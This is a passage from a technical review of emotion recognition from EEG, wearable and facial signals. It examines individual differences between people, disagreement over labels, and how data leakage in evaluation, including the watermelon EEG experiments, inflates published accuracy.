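| C | 60 | 55 | 60 | −5 | always "calm" | always "calm" |

A heart-rate threshold that separates rest from stress in person A will label person B as stressed all the time if B's heart beats faster at rest than A's does under stress. Subtracting each person's resting rate fixes this, but it doesn't help with person C, whose heart slows under stress.

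Training on all three people doesn't solve the problem either. The best single cut-off on the raw rates gets four of the six readings right, and subtracting each person's resting rate raises that to five. Three separate models would get all six, since C's model would learn that a low rate means stress. Within-subject accuracy can therefore be perfect even when no single rule works for everyone. A model that could tell the three people apart could apply a different rule to each, but it would have no rule for a fourth person.

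The size of the gain matters as well as its sign. If a heart rate fluctuates by five beats for no particular reason, A's 15-beat rise still stands out, but a three-beat rise would be indistinguishable from the usual fluctuation. Dividing by a person's usual spread can correct for a small gain, but not for a reversed one.

### Two kinds of domain shift

Li and colleagues treat each person as a separate "domain", with their own joint distribution of signals $x$ and labels $y$. For person $i$, this distribution splits into two factors:

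$$P_i(x, y) = P_i(x)\,P_i(y \mid x).$$

Domain shift can change $P_i(x)$, the distribution of a person's signals, or $P_i(y \mid x)$, what a given signal means for that person. In raw beats per minute, B differs from A in both ways, because B's heart rates are all 20 beats higher and 80 beats is calm for B but would be extreme for A. Measuring each heart rate relative to the person's own resting rate removes B's shift but not C's.

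Unlabelled recordings reveal only the first kind of difference. A rule that any change from rest means stress would work for C, but it would fail for a fourth person, D, whose normal rate of 60 falls to 55 when D relaxes. C and D produce the same readings, so the researcher needs labels to know that 55 means stress for C and relaxation for D.

With EEG, $x$ is a list of hundreds of numbers, so $a$ and $b$ are lists too. People can differ in which electrodes and frequency bands respond to a feeling, and in how strongly they respond. Li and colleagues regard these differences in response as the main difficulty in emotion recognition, because happiness may look different in each person's EEG. A network can learn a boundary that separates happy from sad in the training subjects but is in the wrong place for someone else.

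### Where the differences come from

For EEG, Li and colleagues list brain anatomy, skull thickness, resting brain rhythms and the mental strategies people use in a task as causes of differences between people. The skull weakens the brain's voltages before they reach the scalp, so a thicker skull should reduce both the offset and the gain. The evidence for these causes is mostly indirect. Neural networks can often identify people from their EEG, which shows that stable differences exist, but not which cause produces them or how much each one harms emotion recognition.

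Wearables provide more direct evidence. Mattern, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device*, asked 45 people aged 12 to 77 to write about memories that made them sad, excited, afraid or relaxed. A wristband recorded their pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. Emotion recognition often relies on brief rises in skin conductance, and many participants produced few rises above the usual threshold of 0.05 microsiemens. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.01, but some people still showed hardly any. The gain for this signal is close to zero in such people, so correcting the offset would not make it useful.

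The pulse recordings also varied by person, from nearly clean to corrupted almost throughout, though everyone had been told to keep their wrists still. Only 134 of the 180 emotion tasks produced a clean 20-second stretch of recording, and five people had none. Poor contact between sensor and skin can look like a physiological difference. A flat skin-conductance trace could come from someone who sweats little or from a loose band, and the trace alone doesn't show which.

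Age and medication should matter too, but the usual datasets are poor for measuring how much. Beta-blockers, for example, slow the heart and blunt its response to stress, which lowers both $a$ and $b$. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the VitaStress dataset, which has 21 volunteers, 18 of them men, with an average age of 24. The researchers checked the volunteers' health and asked them to avoid coffee and cigarettes for an hour beforehand. These precautions reduce noise, but they also remove many of the differences found among users of a commercial stress monitor.

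Facial expressions depend on social habits as well as anatomy. People follow display rules, norms about when to show a feeling, and may suppress or exaggerate their expressions. *When You're Smiling* describes a common view in which each emotion has a core facial expression and these habits, along with culture, cause the variation around it. However, expressions vary a great deal even among people with no reason to hide a feeling. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded the facial movements in photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. A model trained on one actor's expressions of anger may therefore fail on another's.

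### People also differ in their labels

People differ in how high they rate on a scale (offset) and how widely they spread their ratings (gain). Suppose E and F feel exactly the same about two film clips, but E rates their arousal as 4 and 6, while F rates it as 6 and 8. With a cut-off at 5, E has one "low" clip and one "high" clip, and F has two "high" clips. A model that measured both people's feelings perfectly, but separated low from high where E's ratings do, would still get one of F's clips wrong. No sensor could fix this error, because it comes from how F uses the scale.

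Rating habits are one likely reason that knowing each participant's more common answer added about five points of accuracy in the original DEAP experiment. They also limit cross-subject accuracy by an amount that is hard to estimate, because a researcher who sees a rating of 8 can't tell whether the participant felt strongly or tends to give high ratings.

Labels based on the experimental condition avoid the rating scale, but they assume that everyone reacted as planned. In VitaStress, participants rested, ran on a treadmill, did mental arithmetic and gave a speech that they believed psychologists would later evaluate, rating their feelings after each stage. Even after the stressful tasks, the average ratings were calm and pleasant, though for mental arithmetic they were close to the middle of both the pleasantness and activation scales. Individual ratings varied widely, and some people reported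 the unpleasant, activated state expected from stress. After the treadmill, most people felt relaxed or happy, but two felt rather sad and tired.

In the two-class version of the task, Schreiber and colleagues labelled all three activities "stress", so a model that correctly recognised a cheerful runner would be marked wrong. The ratings aren't a perfect standard either, since people gave them after each task and some may have been reporting relief. But if many participants weren't stressed, some of the apparent failures on new people are due to incorrect labels.

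Outside raters also differ in how they label the same recording. Chou gives the example of a speech recording that two raters labelled frustration, two labelled anger and one labelled sadness. The vote is tied, so researchers normally drop the recording. Majority voting also leaves out the minority votes on the recordings that are kept, and across Chou's six sets of labels it discards 61% of individual ratings on average.

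Chou attributes disagreement between raters to careless rating, mixed emotions, and differences in raters' gender, age and culture. Adding models of individual raters improved predictions of the consensus label on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations. This should not happen if the disagreement were only noise, so at least some raters seem to disagree in consistent ways. Cross-subject evaluation doesn't test for this by itself, because it holds out speakers, not raters.

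According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, healthy adults recognise the intended emotion about 80% of the time in a standard set of posed photographs covering six emotions. Since people sometimes disagree with the label even on clear, posed examples, a model that disagrees with it isn't always wrong.

### Do emotions have signatures?

Emotion scientists have long disagreed about whether each emotion has a distinctive pattern in the body, and the answer partly determines whether more data could overcome these differences. In the classical view, which includes basic emotion theory, anger, fear and other emotions each have such a pattern. In the constructionist view, "anger" is a name people give to varied episodes, and the body's response depends on the demands of each situation.

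*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares the fingerprint hypothesis with the population hypothesis. Under the fingerprint hypothesis, an emotion's bodily pattern can vary from one instance to the next, but it is consistent enough to identify the emotion and different enough from the patterns of other emotions. Under the population hypothesis, someone may shout, cry, freeze or laugh in anger, and each of these makes different demands on the heart and lungs, so there is no single pattern for a classifier to find.

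Siegel and colleagues tested the two hypotheses with a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults. The studies measured activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. During emotion, 59.4% of the measures increased, but the pattern of increases didn't clearly separate one emotion from another. Results for a single emotion also varied. For 54% of the estimated effects, real differences between studies accounted for at least 30% of the variability. How the studies induced the emotion, such as by showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of this variation.

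Classical theorists' explanations for this variation include differences between nervous systems, attempts to control emotions, and measurement error. Proponents of a weaker version of the theory add that laboratory stimuli are often too mild to bring out the fingerprint. Siegel and colleagues object that these explanations make the classical view difficult to disprove, since any failure to find a pattern can count as noise. Their criticism is fair, though a meta-analysis of laboratory studies can't rule out clearer patterns in intense, real emotions.

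There is some evidence that anger affects the heart consistently. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites Kreibig's review of 134 studies, in which anger raised heart rate and lowered heart rate variability in most of the studies that measured them. But fear and exercise also raise heart rate, so a faster pulse doesn't necessarily indicate anger. Some participants may also have reacted differently, even in studies that found the common pattern.

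*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed research on facial expressions of six emotions in children, people born blind and adults from different cultures. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but they also often express anger in other ways and often scowl for other reasons. Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial movements aren't reliable or specific enough to diagnose an emotion across people, situations and cultures.

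Basic emotion theorists reply that their critics attack an outdated version of the theory by concentrating on faces and six emotions. Responding to Barrett and her colleagues, Cowen and Keltner (2018) argue in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* that people's reports of emotion vary along many dimensions, with gradual transitions between categories such as fear and disgust. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, also found regularities in faces, identifying 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

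Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* points out that both sides of this debate accept some consistency and some variability, and that the useful question is what is consistent. The evidence against a strict bodily fingerprint for each emotion seems strong, but it doesn't rule out average tendencies that a model could use.

The fingerprint hypothesis predicts that a model trained on enough subjects, with good sensors and strong emotions, should learn a pattern that transfers to nearly everyone, so its accuracy on new people should keep rising as the data improve. The population hypothesis predicts that this accuracy will level off once the model has learned the average tendencies. It also predicts that a model can fail in a new situation even on someone it was trained on, because the gain $b$ depends on both the person and the situation.

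Ordinary LOSO scores don't easily distinguish between them. Everyone in a typical dataset is in the same laboratory doing the same thing, so models could have some success on new people even if the population hypothesis is true. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* criticises treating a classifier that works across participants as proof of an emotion's signature, because researchers choose the categories beforehand and then pick stimuli that separate them as clearly as possible. A better test would hold out the person and the situation separately, and then both together.

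Broad dimensions of emotion may be easier to predict in new people than categories. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links heart rate and facial muscle activity to valence, and skin conductance and pupil size to arousal. If those links hold in most people, a model should be able to predict a new person's arousal more easily than it can tell their fear from their anger. EEG results so far give little support for this. None of the four networks Kukhilava and colleagues ran on DEAP did better than always predicting the same value for arousal or valence, though those tests didn't use skin conductance.

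### How much accuracy varies between people

Accuracy can vary widely between users, which an average LOSO score doesn't show. On VitaStress, the best model distinguished rest from "stress" with 89% accuracy, with a spread of 11 points across test subjects. With three classes (rest, running, and mental or social stress), the best average was 79%, with a spread of 18 points. For three of the 21 people, accuracy was below 64%.

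That 79% came from movement data alone. With only heart rate, skin conductance and temperature, no classifier exceeded 66%. As on WESAD, the model may be detecting activity more than stress, and some of the variation between people may reflect differences in how much they fidgeted.

Shahriar (2025), in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, ran leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) tests on three datasets that used the same type of wristband. Average accuracy was 71.5% for telling stress from two kinds of exercise, and 49.9%, no better than chance, for telling mental effort from rest. In the third dataset, ten students wore the wristband during real exams, and the model predicted whether each had a high or low final score. Its accuracy averaged 63.2%, but was above 85% for some students and below 40% for others.

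The exam result is a poor measure of how much emotional responses vary. Each student has only one label, so a student's score is very low if the model puts most of their windows in the wrong group and very high if it puts most in the right one. Extreme scores would be likely even if the students' stress responses were similar. VitaStress is better evidence because each person went through every condition.

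Schreiber et al., Shahriar et al. and Mattern et al. each rescaled the data separately for each person before classifying them. This should have removed most differences in offset, yet accuracy on new people still varied widely or stayed low. Mattern et al. got 32% for four emotions, where guessing gives about 25%. Weak or reversed gains could explain the remaining problem, but so could bad sensor contact or memories that failed to bring back the intended feeling.

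### A new day compared with a new person

The offset and gain can also change within one person from day to day. A test on a new person always includes such changes, because each person is recorded in a separate session. Comparing a model's performance on a new day from a person it was trained on with its performance on a new person therefore gives some idea of how much of the difficulty comes from differences between people.

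Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain EEG-Based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning*, tested one model, EmotionCLIP, on both new people and new days. The model learns to match EEG recordings with written descriptions of emotions. They used LOSO within each of the three sessions to test it on new people. To test it on new days, they trained it on one session and tested it on a later session from the same person.

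| Test | SEED (3 emotions) | SEED-IV (4 emotions) |
|---|---|---|
| New person, average of three sessions | 86.7% | 73.4% |
| Same person, later session | 88.5% | 77.5% |

On this evidence, accuracy is only slightly lower for a new person than for a familiar person on a new day, by about two points on SEED and four on SEED-IV. The headline figure for new people on SEED, 88.7%, comes from the best of the three sessions, and using it would eliminate the gap on that dataset.

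The film clips complicate the comparison. SEED repeats its clips in every session, so both tests there use clips from training. SEED-IV has new clips in each session, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Novel Experiment Setting for Cross-subject Emotion Recognition*, so only its new-person test has the advantage of familiar clips. The model still did better on the new-day test, so a new person probably lowers its score on SEED-IV by more than four points.

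The new-person model also had more training data, from 14 people instead of one, which may hide more of the cost.

A bigger uncertainty is that all these scores come from a "32-shot" setting, in which the model is fine-tuned on a small number of labelled examples, and Yan and colleagues don't state whose examples these are. If they came from the test person, the model had already adapted to that person, and the small gap would be unsurprising. Without the examples, accuracy on new people in SEED was 65.6%, and below 60% for some. There is no matching figure for a new day, so we can't tell from these results whether a new person is almost as easy for the model as a new day.

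Individual results suggest that some people are easier to classify than others. One SEED participant scored above 98% in the new-person test and was also consistent from session to session. Two others scored noticeably lower in the same test, and a fourth was among the least stable over time. With only 15 participants, a few such people can shift the average by several points.

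## Test data that leaks into training

Differences between people can explain why a model fails on new people only if the model worked for the people it trained on, which is doubtful for many published emotion models. Their near-perfect scores on familiar people come from tests in which the model already had information about the test data, either from the training examples or from choices the researchers made while building it. Without this leakage, accuracy often falls to about chance, even for a person whose other recordings the model has trained on.

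### Why neighbouring windows give the answer away

The most common leak comes from cutting trials into windows. EEG drifts slowly, so adjacent seconds of a recording look much alike. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), trials recorded close together share slow drifts, fluctuations in electrode contact and the person's background brain state. Windows from the same trial are even more alike, and they share a label. *Trial-Consistent Learning Improves Reliability in EEG Emotion Classification* describes them as repeated measurements of the same trial, which standard methods treat as independent examples.

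Suppose a researcher cuts a one-minute clip into 60 one-second windows, shuffles them with the windows from other clips, and trains a model on 80% of the total. If window 31 lands in the test set, there is a 96% chance that window 30 or window 32 is in the training set. A model that has stored its training windows can match window 31 to its neighbours and copy their label. The copied label will be right, and it would be right just as often if the researcher had labelled the clips by tossing a coin.

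A k-nearest-neighbour classifier works this way. It keeps every training example and gives a new one the majority label among the k most similar. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) used one with k set to 5 to measure the leak on DEAP. They built a separate classifier for each participant, divided that person's 40 trials into low and high valence at a rating of 5, and described each window by its signal strength in five frequency bands. They varied the number of windows per trial from one to 60.

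They then tested the classifier in two ways. In one, they randomly split each person's windows into five groups (folds) and tested on each group once. In the other, they held out one whole trial at a time for testing.

| Windows per trial | Random folds over windows | Leave-one-trial-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 53% | about 52% |
| 6 | over 90% | about 52% |
| 60 | nearly 100% | about 52% |

With one window per trial, both tests hold out whole trials, and their scores agree. With six, on average four of the other five windows from a test window's trial are in the training set, which is enough for a majority among five neighbours. With 60, about 47 of the other 59 are. The extra windows add no new clips or feelings, and the leave-one-trial-out score doesn't change.

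For an emotion recogniser built for a single user, the relevant score is 52%, which is about chance level. The random folds instead suggest that the classifier can read a person's valence almost perfectly from their EEG, and that the only remaining problem is making it work for other people.

Khan and colleagues used a very simple classifier, and stronger ones are somewhat more accurate. Kukhilava and colleagues list ten results on DEAP, including their own, for tests that hold out whole trials. Accuracy ranges from 58% to 64% for arousal and from 56% to 62% for valence. Their baseline, which always guesses the most common training label, reaches 62.7% for arousal, and only one of the ten results beats it. For valence, always answering "high" gives 56.5%, and most of the results beat that, but by six points at most. Published DEAP accuracies above 90% are so far above these ranges that a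 leak is the first thing to suspect.

### Emotion recognition on watermelons

One possible defence of random folds is that each clip may evoke its own particular feeling, and the model may need some windows from that clip to learn it. Human recordings can't settle this, because the response to a clip and the slow drift of the signal occur in the same minute.

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons. Watermelons have no brain, so the recordings contain only signals such as electrical interference and electrode drift. The researchers recorded each watermelon for over an hour and divided the recording to match DEAP's schedule of 40 one-minute segments, 40 seconds apart. They gave each segment one of four emotion labels, cut it into two-second windows,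 and trained a small convolutional network on a random selection of the windows.

They did the same with EEG from ten people who had been listening to speech. Those recordings contain plenty of brain activity, but none of it is related to the emotion labels.

| What the network had to name | Guessing | Watermelons | People listening to speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the 40 stretches a window came from | 2.5% | 97.0% | 72.7% |
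| The emotion label, windows split at random | 25% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| The emotion label, whole stretches held out | 25% | 24.7% | 25.3% |

The first two rows show how the leak works. Let $x$ be a window, $z$ the stretch of recording it came from and $y$ its label. In a watermelon, a window can carry no information about the label except by revealing which stretch it belongs to, so

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z)\, p(z \mid x).$$

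The factor $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the window came from a given stretch, and $p(y \mid z)$ is the label of that stretch. A network that has learned both can label a window by identifying its stretch. Random splitting makes this possible because every stretch supplies training windows. When the researchers hold out a whole stretch, the network has never seen its label and can only guess.

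Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own watermelon, using 40 one-minute trials and random binary labels. Accuracy under random folds rose with the number of windows, much as it had on DEAP, even though the labels were unrelated to the recordings.

Filtering helps but doesn't fix the problem. Some researchers have argued that neighbouring windows are similar mostly because of slow drift, which a filter can remove. Xu and colleagues therefore tested one frequency band at a time. In recordings from watermelons, the band below 4 Hz gave 88.6% accuracy on the emotion labels, as good as the full signal. Accuracy was 29% to 36% between 4 and 32 Hz, and 52% from 32 to 45 Hz. They conclude that high accuracy is possible in any band. That is too strong, since 29% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But their human recordings gave 44% to 47% above 12 Hz, so much of the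 leak remains at frequencies that emotion researchers want to keep. The strength of people's brain rhythms, unlike electrode drift, stays correlated for minutes at a time.

The resemblance also extends beyond a single trial. In another test, Xu and colleagues arranged the recordings as an image-recognition experiment with 40 classes, each recorded in its own block. They trained a network on 34 classes and tested it on windows from the other six. It couldn't name a class it had never seen, but almost 80% of the time it chose a class recorded just before or after the correct one. This happened with recordings from both watermelons and people. Leave-one-trial-out tests can therefore still be too easy. If an experimenter plays several sad clips in a row, a held-out sad trial will resemble its neighbours for reasons unrelated to sadness. For within-subject tests, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis*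 recommends splitting by block or session instead of shuffling trials.

How much a leak inflates the score also depends on the model. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* compared splits that respected the blocks of an experiment with splits that ignored them, using EEG from 74 people doing memory tasks. Accuracy differed by up to 12.7 percentage points for one standard classifier and up to 30.4 for another. A leaky test can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods, because it favours the one that is better at recognising which part of the recording a sample came from.

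The watermelon recordings show that leakage alone can produce high scores, but not that any particular published model got its score that way. Xu and colleagues say that many EEG studies avoid the problem. For example, the models in the LibEER benchmark scored far above chance on SEED with whole trials held out. But a high score on randomly split windows is not evidence of emotion recognition, because watermelon recordings can produce one too.

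### How the score rises with the leak

Studies differ in how much of the test recordings they include in training. Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva (2023), in *Sneaky emotions*, varied this amount using DEAP valence and a single convolutional network. They divided the 32 participants into five groups and tested on one group at a time. From the test group's windows, they set aside a fixed set for scoring and moved between 0 and 80% of the remaining windows into the training data. They call this share the data transfer rate. Because the scored windows stayed the same and never entered training, any gain had to come from the transferred windows.

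With no data transferred, the network was 50% accurate, below the 55% it would have got by always answering "positive". Accuracy rose with the transfer rate. At a rate of 80%, it reached 75% in one setting and 86% in another, where a smaller scoring set left a larger pool to transfer from. Across all the experiments, the accuracy of one unchanged network ranged from about 50% to nearly 90%. That range is about as wide as the one across the earlier DEAP studies the paper reviews, whose valence accuracies run from 67% to 99% with no clear trend over the years.

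The details fit the neighbour explanation. The rise was steeper for short windows, which contain less information but lie closer to their neighbours in time. It was steeper still when windows overlapped, which can put some of the same samples in both the training and test data. A nearest-neighbour classifier showed the same pattern, with a slower rise. These results came from the version of DEAP already filtered to 4–45 Hz, so removing the slowest drift did not prevent the rise.

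Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues suggest that a short calibration stage might help, since accuracy grew once the network had a few samples from the test person. Their second experiment makes this doubtful. They held out videos instead of people, so the network trained on the same participants watching other clips. When training included no windows from the test videos, accuracy was again 50%, so training on the same people hadn't helped. Accuracy rose only when windows from the test videos were added to training, and those probably included other seconds of the same trials. A product would have to collect its calibration data from different clips, and this experiment gives no reason to expect a gain from those.

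A third experiment is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers tested on the last 12 seconds of every clip and trained on different portions of the first 48. Accuracy rose from 57% with a small portion to 88% with a large one. When the portion was small, training on later seconds worked better than training on the first seconds, and they infer that late EEG is more informative about emotion. But the later seconds are also closest to the test section, and closeness in time would produce the same advantage even in a recording with no brain activity.

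### Choosing features and settings with the test data

Keeping trials whole stops the model from matching neighbouring windows, but researchers can still use the test trials in other ways, two of which are common in EEG work.

The first leak comes from feature selection. EEG gives far more measurements than trials. In DEAP, for example, four frequency bands at 32 electrodes make 128 features, but each participant has only 40 trials. Researchers therefore often keep only the features that differ most between high-valence and low-valence trials. Even if none of the 128 were related to valence, about six would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level by chance. A researcher who selects features using all 40 trials picks ones that happen to separate the test trials as well as the training trials, which inflates the classifier's test accuracy.

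Khan and colleagues measured the effect by training on 70% of each participant's trials and testing on the other 30%. In one version they ranked the features on all the data, and in the other on the training trials only. They also compared two ways of choosing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the number of neighbours and the distance measure in a nearest-neighbour classifier. They chose these either by accuracy on the test trials or by cross-validation within the training set.

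| | Features chosen on all data | Features chosen on training data | Settings tuned on test data | Settings tuned on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP, valence | 77.4% | 62.2% | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| DEAP, arousal | 76.8% | 62.5% | 82.3% | 60.7% |
| DEAP, dominance | 77.2% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 61.6% |
| Watermelon, random labels | 64.0% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 50.5% |

(Dominance is a third rating in DEAP, for how much in control the participant felt.)

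Leaked feature selection added 14 to 17 points of accuracy, and up to 18 when Khan and colleagues used balanced accuracy (also called UAR). Tuning on the test data added 21 to 22 points on DEAP and 27 on the watermelon. Without leakage, much of the 62% score comes from people's ratings being skewed in one direction, since balanced accuracy was only 53% to 59%.

Trying a few settings can raise accuracy by more than 20 points because the test set has only 12 trials per person. A classifier that guesses will get nine or more of 12 balanced trials right about 7% of the time. If a researcher tries 30 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets nine or more. Nine out of 12 is 75%, close to the watermelon's 77.7%. Real settings give correlated results, so it would take more of them to reach the same level, but the highest of many noisy scores on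 a small test set will still be high whether or not any of the classifiers works.

### How common these errors are

Khan and colleagues also looked for these errors in the literature. They searched for journal articles from 2017 to 2023 on EEG emotion recognition with DEAP, favoured the most cited, and selected 101. Two of the researchers read each paper, and the whole group discussed disagreements.

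| Error | Papers that seem to make it | Papers too vague to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of one trial in both training and test data | 58 | 4 |
| Settings tuned on the test data | 33 | 13 |
| Features reduced or selected on the whole dataset | 27 | 8 |
| Features or model picked by test score | 31 | not stated |

Of the 101 papers, 88 (87%) made at least one of the four errors, and 46 made two or more. Feature selection has the worst record relative to how often researchers use it. Of the 37 papers that reduced or selected features, only two clearly did so on the training data alone.

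Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these counts rest on the wording of the papers. Only eight of the 101 linked to their code or trained models, and most of those links were incomplete. Khan and colleagues marked a paper as invalid when its wording gave them reason to believe the error had happened, so some of the 88 may describe sound work badly. The last row of the table is the most debatable. A paper can be counted there for publishing a table of test scores for several sets of electrodes and highlighting the best, which is harmless if readers treat the whole table as the result. In the papers that published such tables, the gap between the best and worst configuration ranged from 0.24 to 49.7 points. The window error is easier to identify from a methods section, and the 58 papers that seem to contain it alone make up more than half the sample.

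Scores inflated by leakage also distort the comparisons in later papers. Khan and colleagues examined the 21 studies that tested comparable within-person models and included a table of earlier results. Only four of the 21 listed a model better than their own, and 13 left out at least three better models that were already published. When accuracy above 90% is normal, a researcher who holds out whole trials and gets 60% will find it hard to present that as progress.

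### Choosing the best training epoch

How long to train a neural network is also a setting to tune, though researchers often don't think of it as one. A network goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Its accuracy on other data goes up and down from one epoch to the next, so researchers save a copy of the network after each epoch, called a checkpoint, and choose one to report. They should choose by accuracy on a validation set that is separate from the test set, but Liu and colleagues found that many EEG emotion studies have no validation set. A study that reports the highest test accuracy from any epoch has tuned the stopping point on the test data.

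Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the gain from this search is real. For each of SEED's 15 participants, they divided the 15 trials of one session into six for training, three for validation, and two pools, A and B, of three trials each. They trained a network for 80 epochs and picked the best checkpoint on pool A, then scored that checkpoint on both pools. Then they swapped the roles of the pools. Let $h_A$ be the checkpoint chosen on pool A, and $a_B(h_A)$ its accuracy on pool B. The two quantities they compared are

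$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\{a_A(h_A) + a_B(h_B)\}, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}\{a_B(h_A) + a_A(h_B)\}.$$

$S$ is the checkpoints' score on the trials used to select them, which is what a study reports when it picks its best epoch on the test set. $C$ is the same checkpoints' score on other trials. $S$ can never be lower than $C$, because the checkpoint selected on each pool of trials is the one that scores highest on that pool. It matters whether $C$ also rises when the researcher searches through more checkpoints.

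In the same-session test, searching more checkpoints raised scores on the trials used for selection ($S$) but not on other trials ($C$). Going from five candidate checkpoints to 80 raised $S$ by 6.24 points for a graph network called DGCNN, while $C$ changed by −1.24 points (95% interval −2.67 to 0.26). The wider search therefore probably did no good on other trials and may have done slight harm. A plain feed-forward network gained 1.96 points on $S$ and lost 0.16 on $C$. Leaving out epochs 1 to 15, to check whether the pattern came from including networks that had barely started to learn, made little difference.

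Suo and colleagues then trained on one session, used a second for validation, and split the trials of a third into the two pools. They did this for SEED, SEED-IV and the five-emotion SEED-V, and this time part of the gain remained.

| Dataset | Network | Gain on the selecting trials | Gain on other trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | DGCNN | 8.06 | 4.47 (1.79 to 7.25) |
| SEED | feed-forward | 5.14 | 4.20 (1.81 to 7.16) |
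| SEED-IV | DGCNN | 7.95 | 4.27 (2.00 to 6.53) |
| SEED-IV | feed-forward | 6.21 | 2.20 (−0.18 to 4.89) |
| SEED-V | DGCNN | 9.08 | 2.75 (0.79 to 4.78) |
| SEED-V | feed-forward | 4.67 | 0.23 (−1.77 to 2.16) |

A likely reason is that some checkpoints suit the new day's recordings better than others, and labelled trials from that day help to find them. If so, the surviving gain is a form of adaptation to the session, which isn't available to someone who switches on the device without labelling any trials first. When the researchers chose the checkpoint on the validation session, which needs no labels from the test day, a wider search produced no clear gain in any of the six cases.

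The two experiments differ in more than the change of day. The cross-session networks trained on whole sessions instead of six trials, and most of their selection pools were larger and so less noisy. Suo and colleagues therefore don't claim that the new session caused the difference. They also had only 15 or 16 people per dataset, used one random seed, and tested everyone on a model trained on that same person's data, so none of these figures can be used to correct a cross-subject score. The results do rule out a standard discount for best-epoch reporting, because the share of the gain that carried over ranges from 5% to 82% in the table, and none carried over in the same-session test.

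A study can easily select its model on the test set and also split windows at random. *Impact of trial-wise and test data leakage on EEG-based emotion classification* by Lei and colleagues (2025), cited by Suo and colleagues, compared normal evaluation with leakage between windows, selection on the test set, and both at once. Testing both together is useful because their combined effect need not equal the sum of the separate effects. For example, a model that already scores 98% through window leakage can gain at most two points from choosing its best epoch on the test set.

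### Why holding out people is not enough

Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) evaluation prevents leakage between windows from the same person. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this using an EEG-like dataset of 30 subjects, with 20 short segments from each. The model's accuracy was 97.0% when the segments were split at random and 26 points lower under LOSO.

Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing only controls which recordings the model trains on. A researcher can still pick the epoch or the settings by looking at the test person's score, as in the original PR-PL recipe on SEED. Each person can then have a different best epoch, so the final score averages 15 or more separate maxima.

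Feature selection can leak across people in the same way, if researchers rank the features on everybody's data before they start leaving people out. Khan and colleagues' textbook example of this error is a 2022 cross-subject study by Anuragi and colleagues. The inflation may well be smaller across people than the 14 to 18 points Khan and colleagues measured within individuals, because one participant out of 32 influences the ranking much less than 12 trials out of 40 do, but their experiments didn't test this. Normalising with the test person's data raises a similar question, but it needs no labels, so a real device could sometimes do it too.

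A LOSO study can go wrong at the validation stage even when it keeps the test person's data out of training and validation. Xu and colleagues trained their network on recordings from some watermelons and tested it on others, using the same four invented emotion labels. When they built the validation set from random windows of the training watermelons' recordings, validation accuracy was 86.1%, but test accuracy was 24.2%, about chance. With the human speech recordings, validation accuracy was 74.6% and test accuracy was 26.7%. When they used separate subjects for validation, validation accuracy was also close to chance, correctly indicating that the network had learned nothing useful.

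If the validation set shares people with the training set but the test set doesn't, the leak steers the researcher towards the wrong model without inflating the final score. Every decision based on that validation set, from when to stop training to how to design the network, favours the version that best memorises the training trials. Nested validation prevents this by holding out people at the tuning stage too.

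Xu and colleagues also conclude that the drop on new people, which researchers usually attribute to differences between individuals, can come from how the network is trained. In the training data of a LOSO study, a network can still easily get a trial's label right by recognising the trial, and so learn little about emotion. It will then fail on a new person, however similar that person is to the training participants. The recordings they used contained no emotional responses, so their results show that this can happen but not how often. If it is common, some of the loss that cross-subject studies attribute to physiology is a training failure, which more varied participants alone would not fix.

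## Models that recognise the person instead of the state

A network that can identify which trial a window came from can often identify the person too. Wang and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 50 people each one-second EEG window came from, and it reached an F1 score of 98.6%. Recognising the person can inflate an emotion model's score only if the way the dataset assigns labels makes some labels more likely for some people than for others.

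### When identity gives the label away

Call the person $i$ and the label $y$. Identity can act as a shortcut only if, for at least some people,

$$P(y \mid i) \neq P(y).$$

Suppose a model learns nothing from a window except who it came from. If everyone contributes the same number of windows, the best it can do is recognise all $n$ people and give each one their own commonest label. Its accuracy is then

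$$A_{id} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_y P(y \mid i).$$

The trivial baseline has an accuracy of $\max_y P(y)$. The difference between the two is how much identity is worth in that dataset.

| Dataset and label | Same answer for everyone | Each person's commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS, acted emotion | 13% | 13% |
| DEAP, high or low arousal | 59% | 64% |
| DAIC-WOZ, depressed or not | 70% | 100% |

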